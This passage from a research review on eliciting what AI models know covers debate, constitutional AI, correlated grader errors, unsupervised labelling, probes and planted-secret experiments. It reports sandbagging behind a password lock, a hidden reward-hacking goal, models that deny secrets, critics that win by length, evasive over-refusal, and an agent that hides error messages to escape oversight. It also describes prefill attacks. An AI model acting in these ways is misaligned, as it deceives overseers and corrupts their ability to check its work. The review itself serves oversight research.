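and Bob loses the same amount. Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and the direction is +1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. The outcome is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Until the last round, a random draw from Bob's new probabilities decides this. The weights grow from round to round, so later mistakes cost more. Alice also gets a small bonus at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's opening estimate.

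Suppose Bob gives a 40 percent chance that a program works. Alice says this is too low and breaks the claim into subclaims about tests the program passes. If Bob's probabilities for those subclaims imply a 95 percent chance that it works, Alice earns an average of 0.55 points times the weight. Bob can avoid the loss by lowering his estimates for the tests, but then he has to defend those numbers in the next round, and a person checks the last round.

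Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can consistently say that the conclusion is false, that each subclaim has a 99 percent chance of being true, and that exactly one of them is false. (If he treated the subclaims as independent, his estimates would imply a 37 percent chance that all 100 are true, and Alice could exploit the inconsistency.) If Alice picks a subclaim and bets that 99 percent is too low, she gains 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 points in the other. Her average gain is zero, so obfuscation doesn't help her even though Bob never finds the flaw.

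#### Probabilities that Alice cannot fault

Bob's probabilities can be incorrect as long as Alice can't distinguish them from the truth, meaning that no test she can run gives a noticeably different average result for them than for the real answers.

The proof that such a Bob exists starts with equal odds for every possible set of answers. Whenever one of Alice's available strategies can detect a systematic error, the proof adjusts the probabilities to reduce it. After a limited number of adjustments, none of her strategies can detect such an error. Each adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out this procedure on a hard problem. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists and needs only somewhat more computation than Alice, but training would still have to find him.

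"Somewhat more" also depends on how Alice splits her claims. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so to reach 100 subclaims, Alice would have to split her argument into a few parts at a time over several rounds.

#### Arguments that survive small errors

The protocol also needs stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

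Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. If there are 60 studies, 40 are in favour and 20 against. Removing the majority takes ten reversals among the 40, so the most efficient way to make the conclusion wrong is to reverse a random quarter of the favourable studies. Each favourable study is then wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is certain to be wrong, which gives ρ = 4. If a conclusion instead needs all 100 of its subclaims to be true, one random failure is enough to make it wrong. Each subclaim is then wrong with probability 1/100 and the conclusion is again certain to be wrong, so ρ = 100.

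Stability matters because an honest Alice has to be able to gain from Bob's mistakes. If her argument is unstable, Bob can deny a true conclusion by making his estimate of every subclaim slightly wrong, and Alice gains almost nothing from each small error.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Let d be the number of levels at which Alice splits the argument. If she can answer every subquestion correctly and has a stable argument, then on almost all questions she can secure

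average payoff ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1),

whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice might use, honest or not, there is a Bob who holds her to

average payoff ≤ (share of her answers that are correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can reduce by using more computation. If η is small enough, an Alice who answers correctly 70 percent of the time can earn only about 70 percent of what honesty would guarantee.

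These payoffs are small; with ρ = 4 and three levels, the guarantee is 1/256 of a point. Still, developers would need only on the order of ρ^d debates, or 64, to see a useful training signal. In the older game, with ten subclaims at each of three levels, Bob would catch a flaw by luck about once in 1,000 debates.

The first guarantee assumes that a single strategy available to Alice can answer all the subquestions, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as a sense in which an AI "knows" the answer. The theorem therefore assumes that Alice has the knowledge and shows that the game rewards her for using it. This is close to the goal of ELK, and it doesn't require anyone to look inside the model. The guarantee also assumes that the human judgement in the last round is right and that training finds the strategies described in the proof. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem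 because of how it defined stability, which three of the current version's six authors found and corrected.

In the vault example, "the diamond is safe" is true only if the camera feed is genuine, nobody has swapped the diamond, the locks held, and so on. One false subclaim reverses the conclusion, so the argument is about as unstable as possible. Many independent sensors would make it more stable, but the worrying plans defeat all the sensors together. The protocol would therefore probably reject many good plans. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot tell a true argument from a false one when both are unstable. For mathematics, where every step matters, they suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check.

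### What a safety case based on debate assumes

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving sketched one in 2025 in which debate training helps produce an honest system. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), their safety case depends on a trusted reward signal and on further assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. Three of these are relevant to elicitation.

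| Assumption | Does it concern elicitation? |
|---|---|
| Debate gives developers a reward they can trust | Yes. The debaters' knowledge has to reach the judge in a form the judge can use. |
| Training converges on good play | Only indirectly. Any method that trains agents through a game faces this question. |
| The model explores enough during training | Yes. Training cannot reward a true argument that the model never makes. |
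| Obfuscated arguments do not defeat the honest side | Yes. The debaters may know that a conclusion is false and be unable to show it. |

The assumption about exploration is easy to overlook. Debate can reward revealing a hidden fact only after some debater has tried it. If both copies of a model strongly tend to avoid a subject, neither will bring it up, and the judge will see nothing wrong. Running more debates between the same two copies might not help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the safety case, say the safety case still has many gaps.

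### When a critic helps an AI judge

The early experiments gave mixed results, which depended largely on whether the judge could see the evidence. In studies where the debaters could quote from a passage hidden from the judge, debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tried weak AI judges on tasks where the judge could see everything, and found small gains or none. The successes with hidden passages are a modest kind of elicitation, because the debaters' advantage was access to a text they could quote.

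Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, where the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer but is less capable than the debaters. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 (a benchmark unrelated to the Alignment Research Center). A proposer solved each problem and defended its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, decided for itself whether to agree. The judge then ruled the solution correct or incorrect. The consultancy version had no critic.

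They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict to see how often it had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate, in points | Judge checked for itself, in consultancy and in debate |
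|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, mainly because the judges approved fewer wrong solutions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points. Neither of the last two changes was statistically significant.

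Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. In every pair the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone wasn't enough for debate to work. There were only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

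The rebuttals contributed almost nothing. When the researchers removed them and kept only the critic's opening, the successful judges reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time. Their scores were also within three points of the critic's own. In effect, they had adopted the critic's judgement, which is desirable if the critic knows more and reports it honestly.

These critics had no particular reason to be dishonest because nobody had trained them to win, but such training could give them one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that debate made a model less likely to exploit its AI judge than ordinary AI feedback did, but only with a limit on critique length. In preliminary runs without the limit, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length.

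### Two studies of human judges

The original proposal had people as judges, and two studies from October 2026 seem to conflict on how well they judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate made people more accurate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric shifted people's verdicts towards whichever side used it.

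Carro and colleagues asked 507 people about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement. Those in the main debate condition then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

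Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. After consultancy it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6 percent isn't far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The debate group also started below 50 percent, so discarding their first answers and guessing would have raised their accuracy on average, which wasn't true of the consultancy group.

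Irving and colleagues had suggested taking a majority vote of several judges. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts this way, group accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. People who were more confident after the debate were also more often right, and weighting the votes by confidence raised the final figure to 65.3 percent. Discussion between the judges did not improve accuracy further.

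AI judges gained less consistently. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Many of these models probably knew the facts already, so debate could add little and could easily confuse them.

Liu and colleagues used four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and 369 people each read one debate and chose between the two accusations. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement. They made the arguments longer, filled them with jargon, added logical fallacies, or arranged the information so that an early impression would persist. They applied each technique to the true accusation in some debates and to the false one in others.

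On average, the techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated effects of all four were in the same direction, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one of them. Thirty percent of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else.

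Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. But each mystery used only one order, and there were only four mysteries, so some of the difference may come from two of them being easier.

Two features of the design affect how much the 8.6 points count against debate. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had shifted the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so they tested rhetoric already selected for swaying judges. They also rewrote one side's arguments without changing the other side's speeches, so the opponent could not point out empty jargon or fallacies in the new arguments, and the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell is about such replies.

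The results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared a plain debate with a manipulated one. A judge may learn something from a debate and still learn less when one side writes to exploit the judge's habits. In both studies, researchers assigned the debaters their positions and already had the answers. In a test closer to the SmartVault, researchers would train both debaters to win, let them choose what to defend, and check whether either reveals a fact the judge could not otherwise learn.

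## Constitutional AI and models that grade models

A debate judge may know less than the debaters. Constitutional AI narrows this gap by giving much of the judging to a model about as capable as the one being trained. If the model being trained knows that a line in a settings file will let an attacker in, a similar grader probably knows it too. But the grader's verdict may not reflect what it knows, and training continues even when it doesn't.

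### From written principles to a reward

Bai and colleagues started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. In their example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for the purpose. The method then runs as follows:

1. The researchers ask the model how its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. It replies that breaking into the network invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law.
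2. They ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises the user not to do it.
3. They repeat the critique and revision, four rounds per prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16.
4. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A feedback model reads the conversation, a random principle and the two responses, marked A and B, and the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" become the label.
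6. A preference model learns from 182,831 of these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trains the fine-tuned model to score well.

If the feedback model gives option A a probability of 70 percent, the preference model learns a mild preference for A. This worked much better than treating every label as certain. When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, it almost always put nearly all the probability on one option. The researchers limited its probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, because otherwise the trained model gave more extreme responses.

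Crowdworkers then compared 52-billion-parameter models in conversation. They found the constitutional models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for harm. The constitutional models also explained their refusals and were almost never evasive. With too much training, though, they became harsh or added stock reassurance to most answers, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

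These results are from 2022. Anthropic, where Bai and colleagues worked, now gives its Claude models a much longer constitution. *Claude's new constitution*, an Anthropic post from January 2026, says the company uses it at several stages of training. Claude uses it to produce training data, including conversations where the constitution might apply, responses that fit it and rankings of possible responses.

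The previous constitution was a list of separate principles. The new one explains the reasons behind them, in the hope that models will apply them sensibly in unfamiliar situations. It keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters, but otherwise the model has more to interpret. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not match the document, and that methods which work now may fail with more capable models. Anthropic's post doesn't specify how much of the reward comes from Claude's rankings and how much from people.

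### Where the method relies on honest reports

In the wifi example, the harm is obvious from the text. Suppose instead that a user asks for a settings file for a company's server, and the model's answer includes a line that the model knows, in ARC's sense, would let an attacker in. That knowledge could fail to reach the training signal at three points.

The first is the critique. If the model points out the dangerous line, the revision can remove it. If it criticises the tone instead, the line stays, and fine-tuning teaches the next model to write lines like it. Bai and colleagues found that critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference. Successful revisions are therefore weak evidence that the models correctly reported what was wrong.

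The feedback model's choice between two responses can also fail to reflect what it knows. In the basic version of the method, the feedback model is a pretrained language model, so its label is a prediction of which letter would come next in a document like the one it is given. If the people who write such documents would miss the dangerous line, the model may choose the response that only looks safer, as a human simulator would. In the version with written reasoning, the labels come from a model that RLHF has trained on human approval, which creates a similar risk.

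Finally, the model has to interpret the principle. One of the 16 principles favours the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give, but it doesn't say whether this person knows what the line in the settings file does. A model could assume that the person knows all the facts, or that the person sees only the text. It might even know that the developers meant the first reading and still apply the second, and no step in the procedure would reveal this.

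### What a grader inherits from human raters

If contractors prefer a well-written summary with the wrong notice period, a grader trained on their choices can apply the same preference to a million new summaries. Bai and colleagues describe a case where something like this probably happened. In earlier work, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless response. "I can't answer that" is harmless, so their choices probably favoured evasion. A preference model trained on those choices then rewarded evasive answers, and the researchers suspect that this made the model trained with it more evasive. New crowdworkers, who were told to prefer thoughtful refusals, rated that model as less harmless in the later stages of its training. The constitutional models avoided the problem because their training used no human labels for harm, though they still learned helpfulness from people.

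Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) report a less direct measurement in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama models to judge which of two assistant responses was more helpful and harmless. The models reached 65.2 percent accuracy when trained on labels from GPT-4o, 65.5 percent when trained on human labels, and 68.0 percent with a method that used no outside labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train GPT-4o may limit its judgement.

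This is suggestive at best. Two graders can each be wrong about a third of the time without making the same mistakes, and the reported results don't show how much their mistakes overlapped. The test also treated the majority vote of four people as the correct answer, so answers that reflected a bias most people share would have counted as correct.

### Blind spots that models share

When a grader fails to flag a flaw, elicitation can help only if the grader knows about the flaw. Studies of shared errors mostly measure whether two models make mistakes in the same cases, and they don't establish what either model knows.

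Even measuring that takes some care, because accurate models agree often by chance. If two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions. If the observed figure is 91 percent, their similarity is

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5,

where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refine this measure so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement, and so that it takes account of how confident each model is.

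In one study, nine models marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of this reflected real differences in accuracy, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was right 51 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41 percent.

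Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, and higher correlations between models that share a developer or a base architecture. Developers who use one of their strongest models to grade another should therefore expect the two to share many errors.

Adding more graders helps less than one might hope. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of ten AI judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. The usual formula for n equally correlated judges gives

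n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21),

so ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth 4.6, and no number of them would be worth 5. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared mistakes. That is good advice where people can supply trusted examples, but nobody can do so for a flaw that every person and every model overlooks.

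A different type of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", which can mark work against a rubric more cheaply. The two types made many of the same errors, even when the vendors' more expensive versions were used. Possible causes include overly literal reading, shared training and conventions missing from the rubric, but the data can't separate them. If the cause is a missing convention, someone has to rewrite the rubric, because better elicitation won't fix the errors.

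### When a second model adds anything

*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) compares debate with AI feedback mathematically. Young represents what each model knows as a set of directions in a shared space, and what the constitution rewards as an arrow of length 1. A model's best possible score is the length of the part of the arrow that lies within that model's directions. Debate gives the judge access to both models' directions.

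Let K be the better model's score alone and η the length of the part of the arrow that only the other model can add. The gain from debate is

Δ = √(K² + η²) − K.

With K = 0.8, the gain is about 0.006 when η = 0.1 and 0.2 when η = 0.6, so a little private knowledge adds almost nothing but a lot can add a great deal.

Young distinguishes three regimes:

- **Shared knowledge.** The second model adds nothing relevant, so η = 0 and debate does no better than AI feedback.
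- **One-sided knowledge.** One debater knows of a better output and the other doesn't. The informed debater can win by revealing it. Young's worked example is slightly different, since each model has something to reveal. Each scores 0.71 alone, and together they score 1.
- **Compositional knowledge.** The best output needs a contribution from each model, so the result depends on whether the debaters cooperate.

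In the compositional regime, too strong an incentive to win can make the output worse. Suppose an output is worth 10 if both debaters contribute what they know, 6 if both only argue their own side, and 2 if only one contributes. Each debater's reward is the value of the output, plus a bonus if it argues its own side. The first debater chooses, and the second does best by making the same choice. With a bonus of 3, the first debater gets 10 by contributing and 9 by arguing, so both contribute. With a bonus of 5, it gets 11 by arguing, so both argue and the output is worth only 6.

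By the result for shared knowledge, a single model grading itself against a constitution does as well as a debate between two copies if AI feedback already draws out everything relevant that the model represents and the judge scores perfectly. A model that knows about the dangerous line but doesn't mention it falls short of K, and an opponent with identical knowledge could then help by mentioning it.

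Young thinks the judge's errors wouldn't matter in this regime because both methods would still reach the same result. The experiments by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal count against this, since a critic that was a copy of the proposer improved the verdicts of some weaker judges.

The formula also gives odd results for nearly identical models. Two lines about one degree apart still span a whole plane, so two such models that score 0.01 each could score 1 together. Young shows that the gain shrinks as models become more alike, but only by also assuming that the arrow lines up equally well with both models' directions.

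Young presents one-sided revelation as a way of eliciting latent knowledge that uses a second model with different training instead of a tool for reading the first model's internals. For instance, a hospital might pair a general model with one trained on medical records. This could help when the judge can recognise the better answer once it is stated. But if a debater reveals only irrelevant facts, no useful information passes between the models, however long they debate. Young offers no experiments, so it is unknown how much real pairs of models would gain.

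### Labels from a model's own consistency

Wen and colleagues try to do without outside graders. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), takes a set of unlabelled claims and looks for true-or-false labels that fit together according to a pretrained model.

Their example has four claims. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The third is that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth is the reverse. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labellings. But a model given "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true can predict that the claim favouring correct code is also true, so labelling both true gets a high score.

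The score for a whole set of labels is

U = α × P − I.

P is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each label after seeing all the others. I counts contradictions, and α sets P's weight. Without I, the search could make the labels easy to predict by marking everything true. On one task, the search almost always did so when the researchers removed the consistency check.

Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

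1. Label eight examples at random.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. Repair any contradictions this creates.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned or prompted Llama models with the resulting labels.

| Task | Accuracy with correct labels | With ICM labels | With GPT-4o labels |
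|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

The blog posts are the most relevant to ELK because people were bad at guessing the bloggers' gender, with an accuracy of about 60 percent. The pretrained model could do much better, and ICM brought out nearly all of that ability without being given the answers. The researchers could confirm this only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

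They also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. An earlier version of the work, published by Anthropic, reported a clearer win with Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the unsupervised assistant won 60 percent of comparisons. In both experiments the scores came from another Claude reward model, so they measure how highly that model rated the responses, not whether the responses were correct.

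Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain where the supervision comes from. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log probability, which is the log probability of the first answer, plus the log probability of the second given the first, and so on. They argue that ICM, debate and some related methods all search for coherent answers, exactly or approximately. Whether this leads to correct answers depends on how well the pretrained model's expectations match the process that generates correct answers.

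That dependence matters for elicitation because both the truth and a typical person's beliefs can be coherent. If a model has learned which thefts people fail to notice, the human simulator's answers about the vault help predict one another. ICM succeeds on questions about common misconceptions, which shows that it doesn't simply reproduce popular errors. But plenty of writers have already corrected those errors, so a simulator of a well-informed person would do just as well.

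### Where consistency picks the wrong concept

ICM can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, since no model could have known about this preference. It might also fail for a developer with an unusual constitutional principle.

The more worrying failure is that something other than truth may stand out. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods for this failure. In place of ICM, it used a simpler procedure that repeatedly feeds a model's predictions back to it as examples. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) had found that this procedure gave similar accuracy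 to ICM with much less compute.

In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem, and a character in the prompt agreed with one solution, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation, which presumably stands out less, usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

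Unbalanced training data was another problem. Developers looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples, so Canavan and colleagues used training sets in which 99 or 100 percent of the command sequences were safe. They measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, which guessing would do 50 percent of the time. No method that learned from these sets exceeded 75 percent. A method trained on correct labels for a much easier task reached 87 percent with the larger model, but only 67 percent with the smaller one.

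The methods were also about as confident about contested political claims as about maths. Combining several methods helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues worry most about hidden failures, because developers would use these methods where they have no correct labels to test them against. The models they tested had 8 and 70 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning, so newer systems might do better. On the other hand, none of the tests involved a model deliberately trying to defeat the method.

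Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM within constitutional AI to label which response follows a principle more closely. They still want people to check that the model interprets the principle as intended.

### Principles about visible conduct

A grader can apply many constitutional principles using only the text of a response. Slurs, threats and advice on breaking into a neighbour's wifi are visible there, and a person can read the same text and overrule the grader. This probably explains much of the success of the 2022 experiments, where short principles worked even though the critiques were unreliable. For conduct like this, constitutional AI needs consistent graders and clear principles far more than it needs ELK.

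The argument is weaker when a principle depends on consequences. Anthropic has a fixed rule that Claude must never give significant help with a biological weapons attack. Overseers can read a page of laboratory instructions but may lack the expertise, which the model may have, to judge how much it would help an attacker. The 2026 constitution also includes a principle that Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee AI. An agent can break this principle by hiding error messages, which can leave its log looking normal.

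Honesty is even harder to grade from text, because a grader that sees only the answer can at best check whether the answer is true, not whether the trainee believes it. A grader that is a copy of the trainee may hold the same belief, but the answer can be compared with that belief only if the copy reports it.

Constitutional AI as a whole doesn't have ELK as a prerequisite, since Bai and colleagues got useful results without it. But its feedback model shares a weakness with a naively trained reporter: it can give the verdict its training made likely even when it has information that points the other way. Debate rewards an opponent for exposing that information, and amplification lets a person ask about it, but constitutional AI has no comparable incentive of its own. For principles about honesty, oversight or technical harm, elicitation is therefore close to a prerequisite, because developers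 need to add another way to get models to report what they know.

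## How well current methods get models to report what they know

Developers have tried to find out what models know by reading their internal computation, training or prompting them to answer honestly, and reading the reasoning that many models write before answering.

Many of the results are good, but researchers can only score a test if they have an answer key, and nobody has one for a vault plan that no person understands. So how much each result shows depends on how the experiment got its key. If people could have checked the hidden fact themselves, a high score is weaker evidence that the method would work on such a plan.

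### Reading a model's internals

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from these numbers. For example, researchers can record the activations for a few hundred statements labelled true or false, then fit a weighted sum that is high for the true ones. They can then apply the probe to the activations for a new statement without asking the model whether the statement is true.

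Since people supply the labels, the probe might track what people believe instead of what is true. In 2022 Collin Burns and others proposed contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels. It turns each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two, p⁺ and p⁻, fit together. It minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

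The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from assigning 50 percent to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

As with ICM's consistency scores, a typical person's opinions can meet this condition as well as the truth can, so a low total doesn't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

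Alex Mallen and others tested probes on "quirky" models in 2023. They fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as whenever the name Bob appeared, according to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026). Probes on the middle layers could often still find the right answer when the model's output was wrong.

So a model can represent the right answer through much of its computation and still output the wrong one, as the argument for dependence assumes. But the researchers designed the errors, so they knew every right answer. The models also answered correctly when Bob was absent, so the probe only had to find information that the models already used in their answers elsewhere.

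A probe detects only what it was built to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. These activation oracles are perhaps the closest thing yet to ARC's reporter. In one example, a model plays the game Taboo and has to steer the user towards the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle's answers identify both the model's goal and the word. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that training on varied questions gives oracles a general ability to put activations into words, even on cases far from their training data.

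Oracles can also make up answers. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) cites two 2026 studies as evidence that oracles are prone to this, and adds that they can recover only what is encoded in the activations they receive. Anyone can check the answer "tree" by looking at the game, but an invented answer about whether the vault's camera feed is genuine may sound as plausible as a correct one.

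### Secrets planted in models

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared methods that read a model's internals with methods that use only its inputs and outputs. They fine-tuned models to act on a fact while denying that they knew it. There were three kinds of secret:

- **A word.** The model gave hints about "gold", "moon" or "flag" without saying the word, which never appeared in its training data either.
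- **An instruction.** Each prompt contained a request, such as to reply in Polish, written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text. The model obeyed the request but would not reveal it.
- **The user's gender.** The model answered questions about health and lifestyle as though it knew the user's gender, which no prompt mentioned.

Cywiński and colleagues first confirmed that the models could use these secrets. For instance, the third model had to answer two-choice questions where the right answer depended on the user's gender. They then told a smaller model, which acted as an auditor, what kind of secret to look for, and it tried to guess each one.

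The best methods exploited the way language models continue text. In a prefill attack, the researchers write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message, because its training to deny the secret may apply only to its own replies. When prompts asked directly for the secret, an auditor using these methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the instruction and the gender.

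Reading activations helped less. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model seems about to produce. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features that people can often interpret. Both work only when the secret is active in the model's computation, and a model can refuse a direct question without first working out the secret. ARC's criteria for knowledge similarly require the relevant feature to be in use in the case under discussion.

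Almost no method revealed the secret word when prompts asked for it directly. In an earlier draft, methods that read activations looked unrealistically effective on this model because its narrow training data had biased the activations towards the secret. Cywiński and colleagues fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. A planted secret can therefore be easier to find than a natural one because of how researchers planted it.

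People could have checked all of these secrets. The encoded instruction was so easy to read that the researchers chose an auditor that couldn't decode Base64. Each secret also fits into a few ordinary words, which the model could produce once a prefill bypassed its denial. Prefilling "The diamond is" would also get an answer from a human simulator, but only the one people already believed.

### Training and prompting for honest answers

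*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on Claude models in five settings. The researchers had the right answers for scoring, but the methods could not rely on labels, examples or anything else that required understanding the test questions. This restriction made the tests closer to cases where people can't check a model's answers themselves.

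| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Answers wrongly when the user seems to intend harm | Answers correctly when the question is neutral |
| Password lock | Does badly at maths unless the prompt contains a password | Solves the same problems with the password |
| Secret instruction | Follows an instruction written in a cipher and denies knowing it | Obeys new instructions in the same cipher |
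| MASK, a published benchmark | Misstates a fact when given a role that rewards lying | States the fact correctly without the pressure |
| Hidden goal | Exploits biases in reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and denies it | Produces text suggesting awareness of the goal when prefilled |

The best training method tested used examples unrelated to any of these settings. In one, an assistant instructed to play down car faults tells a driver that grinding brakes are nothing to worry about. The driver asks whether this advice was honest, and the assistant admits that it wasn't. Fine-tuning on examples like this raised the average rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 percent. Adding a prompt that announced an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65 percent.

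Results varied widely between settings. The combined method reached about 80 percent or more for harm pressure, the secret instruction and MASK, and it recovered 58 percent of the password-locked model's performance. The hidden goal was the hardest setting, where the model answered honestly 36 percent of the time after fine-tuning and 10 percent with prompting alone. Wang and colleagues are unsure how well this model understands its own goal, so some failures may reflect ignorance.

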